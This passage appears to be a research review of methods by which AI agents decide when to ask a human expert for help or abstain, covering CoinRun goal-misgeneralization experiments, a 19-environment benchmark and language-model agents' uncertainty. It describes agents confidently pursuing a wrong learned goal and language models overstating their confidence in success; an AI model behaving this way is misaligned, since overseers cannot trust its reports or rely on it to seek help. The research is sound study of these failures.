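T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

After a million steps, again without constant factors, this is about 3% for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10. With n = 10, reaching 10% would take 10²² steps, because the novice starts without any data and has to cover the whole space with requests. The researchers suggest that a set of earlier examples could help greatly. They also acknowledge that computing the distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has.

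### When there is nobody to ask

A novice with no expert to ask may still be able to abstain. In Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the novice can at each step either abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work for one typical input, and an input's distance from that one measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Unlike asking an expert, abstaining teaches the novice nothing.

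Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Many learning algorithms begin by trying every option once. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, and the reward falls steadily with distance, even one of these careless attempts has an infinite expected loss.

They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. If all T inputs lie at a distance of T, committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose about L × T at once. A novice that never commits may therefore miss a total reward of T, while one that commits even once may lose a similar amount.

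Between these extremes, the algorithm defines a trusted region around the typical input and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps T, or about 14 for a million steps, which limits the expected loss from a single attempt. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there is harmful, then abstains in that cube permanently.

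When inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero because fewer and fewer inputs fall outside the growing region. As with the algorithms that ask for help, the average regret falls very slowly when inputs have many dimensions.

The novice learns from bearable mistakes, so this method suits tasks in which a moderate loss is acceptable. The method also requires a safe way for the novice to do nothing. A surgical robot might be able to safely decline an operation before it starts, but not stop halfway through.

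### Which assumption a practitioner can check

Exchangeability is the easier assumption to test, at least for the recent past. A practitioner can collect 100 new cases from deployment, have someone record the right action for each, and count how often the conformal set contained it. If the target is 90% and the threshold came from a large calibration set, the count should be about 90, with a standard deviation of 3. A count of 75 would be strong evidence that conditions have changed.

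The sample must include cases in which the robot acted without asking. The cases in which it asked already have a human's answer, but they don't show how often the robot was confidently wrong. Repeating the check can detect a gradual change, but past data can't prove that future cases will be similar.

Local generalization is much harder to check because it concerns the probability of catastrophe for actions that nobody should try. An expert can refute it for a given encoding and L by pointing to two nearby situations, one where an action is safe and one where the same action is disastrous. Failing to find such a pair doesn't prove the assumption, since it must hold for every pair, including situations nobody has met yet.

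## A test in which the agent has learned the wrong goal

The moved coin is hard for every family of methods because the novice competently and confidently pursues the wrong goal. Trinh and colleagues used it in what they believe is the first study of asking for help under goal misgeneralization.

### The set-up

Trinh and colleagues trained a novice with PPO on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand wall. They trained a second agent, also with PPO, on levels with the coin anywhere, and used it as the expert in place of a knowledgeable person. In each experiment, the novice played 1,000 test levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever the novice asked for help, the expert chose the action for one time step. A run in which the player hit a monster or ran out of time earned 0.

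The reward included no penalty for asking for help, because the right penalty differs between applications. Instead, Trinh and colleagues varied each method's threshold and compared methods when they asked for help equally often. If two methods both ask on 20% of steps, the one that collects more coins is better, whatever the penalty for asking.

The novice collects some coins even without help because they often lie in its path. In the *CoinRun* version of the test, a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and an ordinary trained agent did so only 3.6 percentage points more often.

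### The novice asks at the wall

Trinh and colleagues tested five probability-based scores: the highest probability, the highest logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the sampled action. All five did better than the novice acting alone, even at very low ask rates, and their results did not differ significantly.

The novice's requests were poorly timed. It rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after running past the coin. Help can still be useful there, because the level continues until time runs out and the expert can turn back for the coin. But it would come too late if the mistake did lasting harm.

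Trinh and colleagues suggest that the novice realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the novice hardly ever stood at the wall with the game still running during training, because the level ended as soon as the player touched the coin. No action had earned a reward there, so training did little to make the novice favor any one action. This would lower its confidence whether or not it noticed the missing coin.

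An experiment by Langosco and colleagues favors the simpler explanation. They gave their agent an end wall that it could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and continued to the right every time, although it had passed the usual end of the level without finding the coin or receiving a reward.

### Unfamiliar images and random requests

Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, hoping that an image with a coin in the middle of a level would get a high novelty score. The detector clearly beat the probability-based scores when its input was the novice's hidden features, taken from the last layer before the output, but barely beat them when its input was raw images.

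The detector's success had little to do with the coin. The detector triggered requests for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. They therefore had the agent ask at random, with the same probability at every step. This did significantly better than all five probability-based scores and about as well as the detectors.

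Some arithmetic shows why random timing is hard to beat here. Suppose a level takes 100 steps, the novice asks on 20 of them, and there are 15 steps during which the expert could steer the player toward the coin. A novice that asks at random makes three requests in this period on average, and the chance that it makes at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

A novice that saves all 20 of its requests for the wall ends up making no requests. Trinh and colleagues give much the same explanation, that random requests bring in the expert before the novice has made its mistake.

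In this test, the probability-based scores did worse than random asking, which pure noise would have matched, so they directed requests away from the moments when help was most useful.

The comparison at equal ask rates favors random asking in one respect, because it ignores the burden of switching control. In the example, the 20 random requests per level form about 16 separate interventions averaging 1.25 actions each, and few people would agree to take over that often for so short a time. By Hoque and colleagues' measure, with a delay of five steps per switch, the expert's burden is 16 × (5 + 1.25) = 100 steps. A single block of 20 requests at the wall creates a burden of 5 + 20 = 25 steps.

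### What the skylines did

Trinh and colleagues trained two skylines with PPO on the test levels to find out how much better a coordination policy could do. One received the screen image and the other received only the novice's hidden features.

Both did far better than every other method, including random asking. They even beat the expert playing alone on the kind of level it had trained on. This is possible if the novice plays better in some states. The expert had to learn a more varied task and may have ended up worse at jumping or dodging. If so, V(expert) − V(novice) is negative in those states, and help would do harm.

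| Input to the skyline | Ask rate with the coin present | Ask rate with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Novice's hidden features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

"Absent" presumably means off the screen, since every test level contains a coin and touching it ends the level. The skyline with the image learned the obvious strategy, calling the expert when the coin comes into view. The skyline with the novice's features mostly asked for help near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Trinh and colleagues confirmed that the coin lay on a ledge in a sizable part of the skylines' training data. An expert who takes over at a ledge will therefore often land on the coin, so asking near ledges works without information about the coin's position.

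### Whether the novice represents the coin

Trinh and colleagues infer from this difference that the novice's hidden features do not capture the coin at all. The second skyline trained on the test levels and would have benefited from asking for help when the coin appeared, but it learned a strategy that ignores the coin. The absence of the coin from the hidden features would explain why the probability-based scores and Deep SVDD both missed it.

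The inference conflicts with Trinh and colleagues' own explanation of the requests at the wall, because a novice whose features do not capture the coin cannot notice that it is missing.

Independent evidence suggests that the agent represents the coin weakly or not at all. Langosco and colleagues compared their critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the predictions at any stage.

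Other evidence suggests that the last hidden layer still carries some information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have. The network computes its action probabilities from that layer, so if the coin affects the agent's actions at all, the layer must carry some information about it. Their agent was a different network from Trinh and colleagues' novice, but the two had nearly the same training.

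The network may also represent the coin in an earlier layer and lose that information in later ones. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a PPO agent trained on the original CoinRun, where the coin is at the end of the level. It found a pattern of activity, which it labeled "coin", in the third of the agent's five convolutional layers (the layers that process the image). In one run, the critic's estimate of the chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. That agent played a slightly different version of the game and trained for about two billion steps. Its "coin" pattern may also actually represent a coin next to a wall, which would be of little use when the coin moves.

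Finally, the second skyline's features may have contained information about the coin that it did not learn to use. Asking at ledges already worked very well, so training gave it little incentive to use a faint signal. Its ask rates differ by a factor of two depending on whether the coin is present, but this could be due to the coin itself or to something that varies with it. The preference for ledges does not easily explain the difference. If coins often lie on ledges, the skyline should ask more often with a coin in view, unless it usually asks before the coin appears on the screen.

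### A probe that would settle it

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. To test whether the novice's network represents the coin, researchers could copy images from the test levels, erase the coin from each copy, and run the novice on both versions. They would then train a probe on each layer to tell the two versions apart, and test it on new levels. The probe could not succeed by recognizing ledges, because both images in a pair have the same ledges, walls and enemies. An AUROC near 50%, even with a flexible probe, would support Trinh and colleagues.

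The answer matters because each possible result calls for a different remedy.

| Coin readable in a middle layer | Coin readable in the last hidden layer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Give the coordination policy the image, or train the novice differently |
| Yes | No | Give the coordination policy the middle layer |
| Yes | Yes | Look for a better score or coordination policy on the same features |

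A detector might still fail to single out the coin among the middle layer's distractions.

A probe can find information that the novice never uses, so researchers can test whether the novice uses it by changing the network and watching its behavior. Hilton and colleagues edited an agent's weights to remove the pattern they had identified as "buzzsaw", one of the game's obstacles. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other abilities did not measurably change. The unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited agent must still have had other ways of detecting them. The same edit for the coin would show whether the coin affects the novice's actions and confidence.

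Another simple check would be to retrain the skyline on levels in which the coin never lies on a ledge. If it then learned to ask for help when the coin appears, the novice's features must already have contained information about the coin.

### Asking after a long time without success

Plaut summarizes a follow-up study by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), which is under submission. In it, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level after a request. The study also uses a new baseline, in which the novice hands over control at the start of a level with some fixed probability and otherwise plays the whole level alone.

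Two simple rules did best. One asks for help when the highest probability is below a threshold, and the other at each step asks with a small fixed probability q. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat the random baseline. The study also covered Maze, another game from Langosco and colleagues' tests, in which a mouse learns to go to the upper right corner instead of the cheese. The simple rule again did better than the sophisticated detectors.

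The rule with the fixed probability is the random asking of the first study under another name. When the handover is permanent, it works as a rough timer, because the chance that the novice has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

Suppose the novice collects the coin at step 50 in 80% of levels, and in the other 20% runs past it and stands at the wall until time runs out at step 500. With q = 0.5%, it asks for help in 22% of the levels it would have solved and 92% of those it would have failed, or 36% of all levels. If the expert then takes over and always gets the coin, the success rate is about 98%. Handing over a random 36% of levels at the start would give only 87%.

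In effect, the rule is to ask for help after a long time without success. It doesn't require a model of the coin, the image or the novice's uncertainty. It works because a long run in these games is probably a failing one.

Permanent handover may also explain why the highest probability did so much better than in the first study. If the novice asks for help at the wall and the expert takes over for only one step, the expert moves one step to the left, where the picture looks ordinary again, and the novice may run straight back. If the expert stays in charge, the expert can walk all the way to the coin. Under these conditions, low confidence is another sign that the run has already failed.

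Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best. Average returns in the CoinRun test range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the novice alone collected most of the coins, which left little room for improvement.

Plaut also points out that the timer works only because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall at step 50 killed the player, the novice would have asked in 22% of the levels it was about to fail and in 22% of the others, which is no better than asking at random at the start. Requests prompted by low confidence at the wall would also come too late. Plaut proposes this change to CoinRun as a harder test, which would favor a method that recognizes the coin when it appears.

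### What follows for other agents

Trinh and colleagues blame PPO, which they think fails to capture anything not immediately relevant to the reward, and conclude that a rule for asking for help must suit the novice's training algorithm. Their experiment cannot show that PPO is at fault, because they tested no other algorithm. The training levels leave the goal ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training may result in goal misgeneralization if two substantially different goals fit the training situations equally well. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

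How often an agent learns the wrong goal, and which wrong goal it learns, depends on what the network learns most readily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one the agents reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which the agents had never seen, with 100 runs for each pair.

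The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each of 108 agents, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If a blue cross has a score of 2 and a red ring a score of 0.5, the agent should choose the cross 82% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which one the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the other pairs.

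This is a problem for methods in which the agent asks for help only when it is uncertain. An agent with settled preferences among unfamiliar objects will probably go straight to one of them, even if its designer wanted the other. But Brown and Young recorded choices, not action probabilities, so the link between settled preferences and confidence still needs to be tested.

They also found that after training on a second object, agents still valued the color and shape of the first, even when the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent's last round of training may therefore be a poor guide to when it should ask for help.

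However, these preferences are partly predictable from the agent's training history. Brown and Young built a model that describes each agent with ten numbers, although the networks have 4.8 million weights. When fitted only to agents with one round of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A designer could use such a model to list the situations in which the learned goal and the intended one would probably lead to different actions, and make the agent ask for help in those situations however confident it is. This would work only for objects and features that the designer has thought of.

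Such predictions may not carry over from one environment to another. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on color. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied on color. Both studies used PPO and mazes. Brown and Young tested only one network design and trained each agent only once.

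The implications of the coin experiments for language models are less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin to explain how general-purpose AI can become misaligned, but Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models. A model trained to predict large amounts of text can benefit from representing many things that do not affect a later reward, so missing representations may be less of a problem in language models than in CoinRun. The ambiguity would remain, because a model can represent two possible goals and still have learned to pursue the wrong one.

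## The three families across nineteen environments

Moving the coin is one kind of change in one game, so the methods may rank differently elsewhere. Danesh and colleagues, a team that includes Trinh and Plaut, compared methods in 19 environments, from small grid worlds to a simulated robot arm. With each method, the agent had to decide when to ask for help on new tasks, without access to those tasks or the expert during training.

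The first of the study's several versions reports 23 methods and a later one reports ten, but the difference seems to come from how the methods are counted. Five confidence scores, one OOD detector and four simple rules make ten. The detector and the skyline can each receive seven combinations of inputs, and counting each combination separately gives 5 + 7 + 4 + 7 = 23. The two versions differ on one important result, the comparison between confidence scores and novelty scores.

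### Grids, games and a robot arm

| Group | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 | Small grids | Larger or more complex grids | PPO agent trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels | PPO agent trained on the test tasks |
| CLIPort | 5 | Known objects and colors | New shapes and colors | Rule-based program |

In one MiniGrid task, the player must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, first on a 5 × 5 grid and then on an 8 × 8 grid. In another, stepping into lava is fatal. The Procgen games have computer-generated levels, which are easy in training and hard in testing. They include CoinRun, but the test here doesn't move the coin. In CLIPort, a robot arm follows written instructions to pack boxes, sort piles or stack blocks.

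In all three groups, the novices earned on average less than half as much as the experts on the test tasks, so even help at an arbitrary moment was very useful. Trinh and colleagues' novice had much less to gain because it collected most of the coins without help.

### One number for six help costs

The right help cost depends on the user, so Danesh and colleagues tested six. Each is a fraction α of R̄, the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, where α is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 5/6 or 1. (The formula printed in the first version subtracts the cost on every step, whoever acts. The revision corrects this.)

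To summarize the six results, they plotted the average return against α and computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is a different measure from the AUROC.

Suppose the expert alone earns 10 in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and the novice alone earns 4. Every run takes 50 steps.

| Policy | Reward before costs | Requests | Return at α = 1/6 | Return at α = 1/2 | Return at α = 1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
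| Never ask | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Always ask | 10 | 50 | 8.33 | 5 | 0 | 3.47 |
| Ask at random half the time | 7 | 25 | 6.17 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.40 |
| Ask on the 10 most useful steps | 8 | 10 | 7.67 | 7 | 6 | 5.69 |

Always asking is the best of these policies when the penalty for asking is smallest, but it earns no reward at α = 1. The selective policy has by far the largest area because it does well at every penalty level.

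For a policy that behaves the same at every cost, the curve is a straight line, because each request subtracts an amount proportional to α. The area under a straight line equals its width times its height in the middle:

AUC = 5/6 × (return at α = 7/12).

For the selective policy, this is 5/6 × (8 − 2 × 7/12) ≈ 5.69. The AUC therefore ranks such policies exactly as they would rank under a single help cost of about 58% of the expert's average reward per step. Testing six costs adds information only if a method can choose a different policy for each cost, for example by always asking when the help cost is low. The methods seem to have done this, because the first version reports more than 2,600 policies, and 23 methods × 19 environments × 6 costs = 2,622.

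Danesh and colleagues tested each method on 1,600 tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 256 of the results for each cost at random, computed the AUC, and repeated this 1,000 times. Averages of 256 results vary more than twice as much as averages of 1,600, so error bars based on these draws overstate the uncertainty.

### Rehearsing the test with a weaker novice

Most of the methods have a setting, such as a threshold, that the designer must choose. The designer can't try different values on the test tasks with the expert, because neither the tasks nor the expert is available. On the training tasks, the best setting is never to ask for help, because the novice has already mastered them. duo-ai describes the difficulty as having to anticipate how well an agent will collaborate after training in isolation.

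Danesh and colleagues' solution, *simulated validation*, rehearses the test with substitutes:

| | Real test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |
| Novice | Fully trained novice | Weakened novice, with less training |
| Expert | Expert | Fully trained novice |

The method tries each candidate setting in the simulated test and keeps the one with the highest AUC. The fully trained novice is a good substitute for the expert because it plays the training tasks well, and the weakened novice substitutes for the real novice on new tasks because it plays the training tasks as badly as the real novice will play the new ones.

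Ideally, the weakened novice earns as much on the training tasks as the fully trained novice will earn on the test tasks. If the fully trained novice earns 9 in training and 4 in the test, the weakened one should earn about 4 in training. Matching these earnings exactly in every environment would have taken too much computation, so the first version sets two looser limits. In training, the weakened novice may earn at most half of what the fully trained novice earns there, and at most five times what the fully trained novice earns in the test.

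These limits allow the simulated test to differ greatly from the real one. If the novice earns 9 in training and only 1 in the test, a weakened novice that earns 4.5 satisfies both limits. Help could then about double the return in the simulated test but raise it nine or ten times in the real one. The chosen threshold would probably make the novice ask too rarely.

The first version leaves out several environments that did not meet the limits. A novice that earns almost nothing in the test is likely to break the second limit, so the benchmark may contain few tasks on which the novice fails almost completely. To apply the limits, the designer must also know the novice's average return on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict test performance without knowing something about how training and test differ. But a designer who can measure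 this return has already run the novice on the test tasks, and could use the same runs to see how its scores change there.

A more fundamental limitation is that the weakened novice makes its mistakes on ordinary training tasks, so the simulated test includes no unfamiliar situations. It may still be a fair test for a confidence score, if a poorly trained novice and a confused one show similar uncertainty. But a novelty score has nothing new to detect, so its threshold depends on whether the weakened novice happens to fail more often in the rarer training situations.

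The two novices' scores may also be distributed differently. Danesh and colleagues take the candidate thresholds from the weakened novice's scores and apply them to the fully trained novice. Suppose the weakened novice's highest probability is below 0.5 on 30% of its steps. The fully trained novice has had more time to become certain, so its highest probability might be below 0.5 on only 5% of steps. A threshold chosen to produce a 30% ask rate would then produce a 5% rate.

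### No method wins often

The revision compares the five confidence scores, Deep SVDD and four rules that ignore the situation: always ask, never ask, ask with a probability of 50% at every step, and ask with a fixed probability chosen through simulated validation. The whole study took 1,347 GPU hours.

No method had the highest average AUC in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that there is no single best method and that good results in one environment may not transfer to another. The count of first places is weak evidence for these conclusions. If all ten methods were equally good, each would average 1.9 first places by chance, and one of them would probably reach four. The count also leaves out margins, so a method that came a close second in every environment would have no first places.

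The same caution applies to the evidence for simulated validation. According to the revision, the methods that use it collectively did better than the others in 14 of 19 environments, and they include three of the four most successful methods. But seven of the ten methods use it, so if "collectively" means that one of the seven came first, that would happen by chance in about 13 environments.

Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat Deep SVDD in several environments, and Danesh and colleagues call it "a surprisingly strong baseline". The result from the moved coin therefore extends to other kinds of change. There are at least three likely reasons for this result.

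One is that the novices are weak. In the example above, the novice earns 40% as much as the expert, so for any α below 0.6, always asking is better than never asking. When help is worth this much, asking roughly the right number of times matters a great deal, and an agent that asks at random can do that.

Another reason is that a probability of asking carries over from the simulated test to the real one. An agent set to ask 30% of the time will do so with any novice and in any environment, while the same threshold can produce very different ask rates.

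The third is that the benchmark, like the test with the moved coin, has no penalty for switching control, and asking at random causes many switches. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the real cost of help may vary with time and context, and that simulated experts may lack the variability and biases of people.

### Confidence scores against Deep SVDD

The first version reports that the probability-based methods did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. In the revision, they do better in one, Deep SVDD does better in two, and the two families tie in the other 16. The revision still suggests that practitioners may prefer confidence scores, but the remaining argument for them is that they need less computation, since the comparison no longer shows that they make better decisions.

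The ties do not prove that the families are equally good. The error bars show the standard deviation across each family's variants, which are the five confidence scores in one family and the detectors with different inputs in the other. Suppose three detectors have AUCs of 2, 3 and 7, and three confidence scores have AUCs of 4, 4 and 4. Both families average 4, so they would count as tied, although one detector is far better than every confidence score. A designer would need to know whether that detector also does best in other environments, which the family average does not show.

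Deep SVDD is the only OOD detector in the study, and Danesh and colleagues ran it with the default settings of PyOD, a library of outlier detectors. Other detectors gave very different results on simulated robots and moon landers, so Deep SVDD's results are a poor guide to OOD detection in general.

The detector's training data could be another handicap. According to the revision's appendix, the detector learns from 64 runs of the weakened novice, but in the test it monitors the fully trained one. This probably matters little if the detector's input is the raw image. But if its input is the novice's hidden features, the same image can produce different features in the two networks, so the detector might respond to the change of network as well as to the change of environment. Training the detector on the fully trained novice's features would be a simple improvement, and the designer has everything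 needed to do it.

### Which way the threshold points

The revision gives two opposite rules for when the novice should ask for help. In the main text, the novice asks when the score is at or above the threshold, which is right for a novelty score but wrong for a confidence score. In the appendix, the novice asks when the score is below the threshold, which is right for a confidence score. A novice that applied the appendix rule to a novelty score would ask in the most familiar situations and act alone in the strangest ones.

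The source code of Duo, a related library documented as duo-ai, follows the appendix in having the expert act when the detector's score is below the threshold. This rule looks reversed because PyOD normally gives unusual inputs high scores. However, Duo's *PyOD (experimental)* explains that the library uses its own modified copy of PyOD, which could define the score differently. Duo's code may also differ from the code that produced the published results.

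A reversed rule would be hard to notice from the results. In Duo, as in the benchmark, the candidate thresholds range from the lowest score to the highest. In a familiar environment, a reversed detector could therefore still produce any ask rate from about 0% to 100%, but it would ask at the wrong moments. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, it would ask in the most familiar fifth of the training situations. In a new environment where few inputs look familiar, it would ask even less often.

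Such a detector could still tie with confidence scores if neither family timed its requests well, so the published results don't rule out that the benchmark ran its only OOD detector with the wrong sign. Rerunning it with the opposite sign would settle the question. Until then, the comparison is weak evidence against OOD detection.

### Proposing policies and choosing among them

Danesh and colleagues split every method into a *proposer*, which generates candidate policies, and a *validator*, which predicts how well each will do in the test and chooses one. For a confidence score, the proposer supplies the eleven thresholds and simulated validation chooses among them. If a method does badly, either the proposer did not supply a good policy or the validator did not choose it. The journal version, *YRC-Bench*, presents this split as a general way to diagnose learning methods.

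To find out which part is at fault, the researchers replaced one part at a time with an ideal version. The ideal validator measures each candidate on the real test tasks with the real expert. The ideal proposer uses PPO to train neural networks on those tasks, the same method that produced the skylines.

Suppose a method has three candidate thresholds whose AUCs in the real test would be 3.0, 4.8 and 5.2, and simulated validation selects the second. Ideal validation would select the third and raise the AUC by 0.4. If a network trained by PPO would reach 7.0, no choice among the three thresholds could close the remaining gap of 1.8.

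In the revision, the ideal validator brought little improvement except in CoinRun and BossFight, a game of combat against increasingly difficult enemies. The ideal proposer brought substantial improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the methods are limited mainly by their narrow class of policies, since each method can only compare one number with a threshold.

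The result for the validator is somewhat too favorable. The researchers made the replacements only in the best method for each environment, and a method is more likely to come first if simulated validation happened to choose a good threshold for it. The other methods might have improved more with a better validator, especially Deep SVDD, whose threshold came from a rehearsal without unfamiliar inputs.

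The conclusion about the proposer is better supported. Training on the test tasks alone does not explain why PPO does better, because the ideal validator uses the same tasks to find the best of the eleven thresholds and gains little. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from what a network can do beyond applying a threshold. For example, it can recognize a ledge in the picture and ask for help there even if the novice's probabilities are the same as on open ground.

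However, the experiment does not show how to find such a network without access to the test tasks and the expert. Every reinforcement-learned policy in the comparison had that access, so it serves as a skyline rather than a competitor. The first version also describes a mode in which PPO trains the coordination policy without that access. This mode would be a fair competitor, but it is not among the revision's ten methods. The experiment therefore compares only two of the three families as practical methods.

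Danesh and colleagues expect difficulties with richer policies. A network with millions of weights has many more ways to fit the peculiarities of the simulated test than eleven thresholds do. It could learn where the weakened novice fails on the training levels, which may have little to do with where the real novice fails on new ones. They warn that their validator may not be reliable enough to prevent this.

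### Where the gap is large

Danesh and colleagues use PPO for the skyline instead of human judgment because people may be bad at recognizing when an AI agent needs help. Duo's *Skyline* explains that a situation can be hard for an agent and easy for a person, or the reverse. PPO does not always find the best policy, so the true limit could be higher than the skyline.

In three environments, the practical methods came close to the skyline. On the key-and-door task, the rule based on the highest logit matched it. On the lava task, the closest methods were the margin and a version of Deep SVDD that receives the novice's hidden features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that lava creates a clear boundary between steps where the novice is confident and steps where it is not. In Climber, a Procgen game in which the player climbs upwards, the confidence scores were statistically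 indistinguishable from the skylines.

On all five robot-arm tasks, even the worst skyline did better than the best practical method. The gap was smallest in packing boxes, where the worst skyline scored 0.83 and the best practical method, which used confidence scores, scored 0.73, a difference of about 14%. On the other four tasks, the worst skyline led by 21% to 40%.

The way the robot chooses its actions may contribute to this. Its network scores every point in the camera image for picking up or putting down an object, and many neighboring points on the same block are equally good. If the robot is certain which block to grasp but spreads its probability evenly over 20 points on it, its highest probability is only 5%. The same problem occurs at the fork with two equally good routes. Adding up the probabilities for each object before computing a confidence score might help, but the benchmark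 does not test this.

The skylines also give moderately strong evidence that the raw observation is useful for deciding when to ask. In 15 of the 19 environments, the best skyline received the raw observation, either alone or together with the novice's hidden features or action probabilities. Four of the seven input combinations include the observation, so chance alone would produce about 11 such environments on average, and 15 or more only about 4% of the time.

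The advantage was clearest in Procgen and CLIPort, where the observations are detailed images. It almost disappeared in MiniGrid, where the observation is a short symbolic description that the novice's features can easily preserve. The moved-coin result fits this pattern, since only the skyline given the screen image learned to ask for help when the coin came into view.

These results are for policies that could learn from the test tasks. A policy that can't may do worse with the raw observation, because it can learn to rely on details of the training levels that later change. Danesh and colleagues think the skyline's method could be useful for agents that keep learning after deployment. If an agent works in its new environment for a long time and the expert remains available, it can train under the test conditions and use its own requests to learn when asking for help is worthwhile.

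## Language-model agents that lack information

A language model that writes software or books flights often has all the skill its task requires but lacks a fact that only the user knows, such as the preferred departure time. It needs an answer from the user, whereas a novice in CoinRun needs help from someone who plays better than it does. The answer is useful to the extent that it improves on the agent's best guess.

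The expert therefore doesn't need to be more skilled than the novice. A manager who can't program can still say which time zone a daily sales report should use. More training doesn't remove the need to ask, because the agent can't learn what this manager wants from any training data. The agent can also look for the answer in old emails, tests or records instead of asking.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

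A shopping agent may be uncertain because many similar products fit the request, or because the user asked for a shirt without naming a color or size. A single confidence score would be low in both cases, although only the missing color or size calls for a question. Matsnev separates the two kinds of uncertainty by having the model output two numbers. *Action confidence* is its estimate of how likely the next action is to bring the task closer to completion, given its understanding of the task. *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask when request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

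To test this, Matsnev deleted details from half the tasks in a simulated web shop and a simulated household, for example changing "put a mug on the desk" to "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about such a task received the full request. The table shows the average F1 of five language models. F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's requests for clarification that concerned incomplete tasks, with recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked.

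| Method | Web shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, with earlier scores kept in view | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Request uncertainty and action confidence | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helps, but the standard of comparison is low. Half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Only one of the five models beat that F1 in the web shop, where GPT-5.1 asked about just 11% of the incomplete requests and 73% of its questions concerned complete ones. Deleting details may make shopping easier because more products fit the request, whereas an agent given a complete request may fail to find the product and ask because it is stuck.

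Matsnev also found that the extra reporting lowered the average success rate across five test environments from 28.6% to 27.0%, and suggests that the model has to divide limited reasoning between the task and its own uncertainty. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could be due to chance. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1 on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

### How much stated doubt is worth

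Earlier tests on multiple-choice questions showed that badly calibrated token probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. The evidence from agents is weaker. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate in every environment Matsnev tested, by an average of between 24 and 66 percentage points.

In the household, failed runs were longer, and the method of combining confidence figures over a whole run gave longer runs lower scores. The combined score predicted success with an AUROC of 90% to 96%, but the AUROC was still 92% to 94% when Matsnev replaced the reported figures with random numbers. A score based only on the number of steps reached 96% to 99%. A timer worked in CoinRun because it used the same information. On the simulated websites, the number of steps predicted success no better than guessing.

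*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The model can't see the target pattern, and the person can't see the pieces. The model's token probabilities put its average confidence at 97%, but it chose the right piece only 53% of the time. Separately asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one reduced the calibration error from 44 percentage points to 15. These stated probabilities distinguished right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 65%.

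The stated beliefs reflected some causes of error but not others. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the beliefs rose from 1.29 to 2.77. This increase in entropy is like going from an even split between about 4 pieces to one between 16. Adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the entropy. An agent that used these beliefs to decide when to ask for help would ask about vague instructions but often fail to ask when a clear description fits two pieces.

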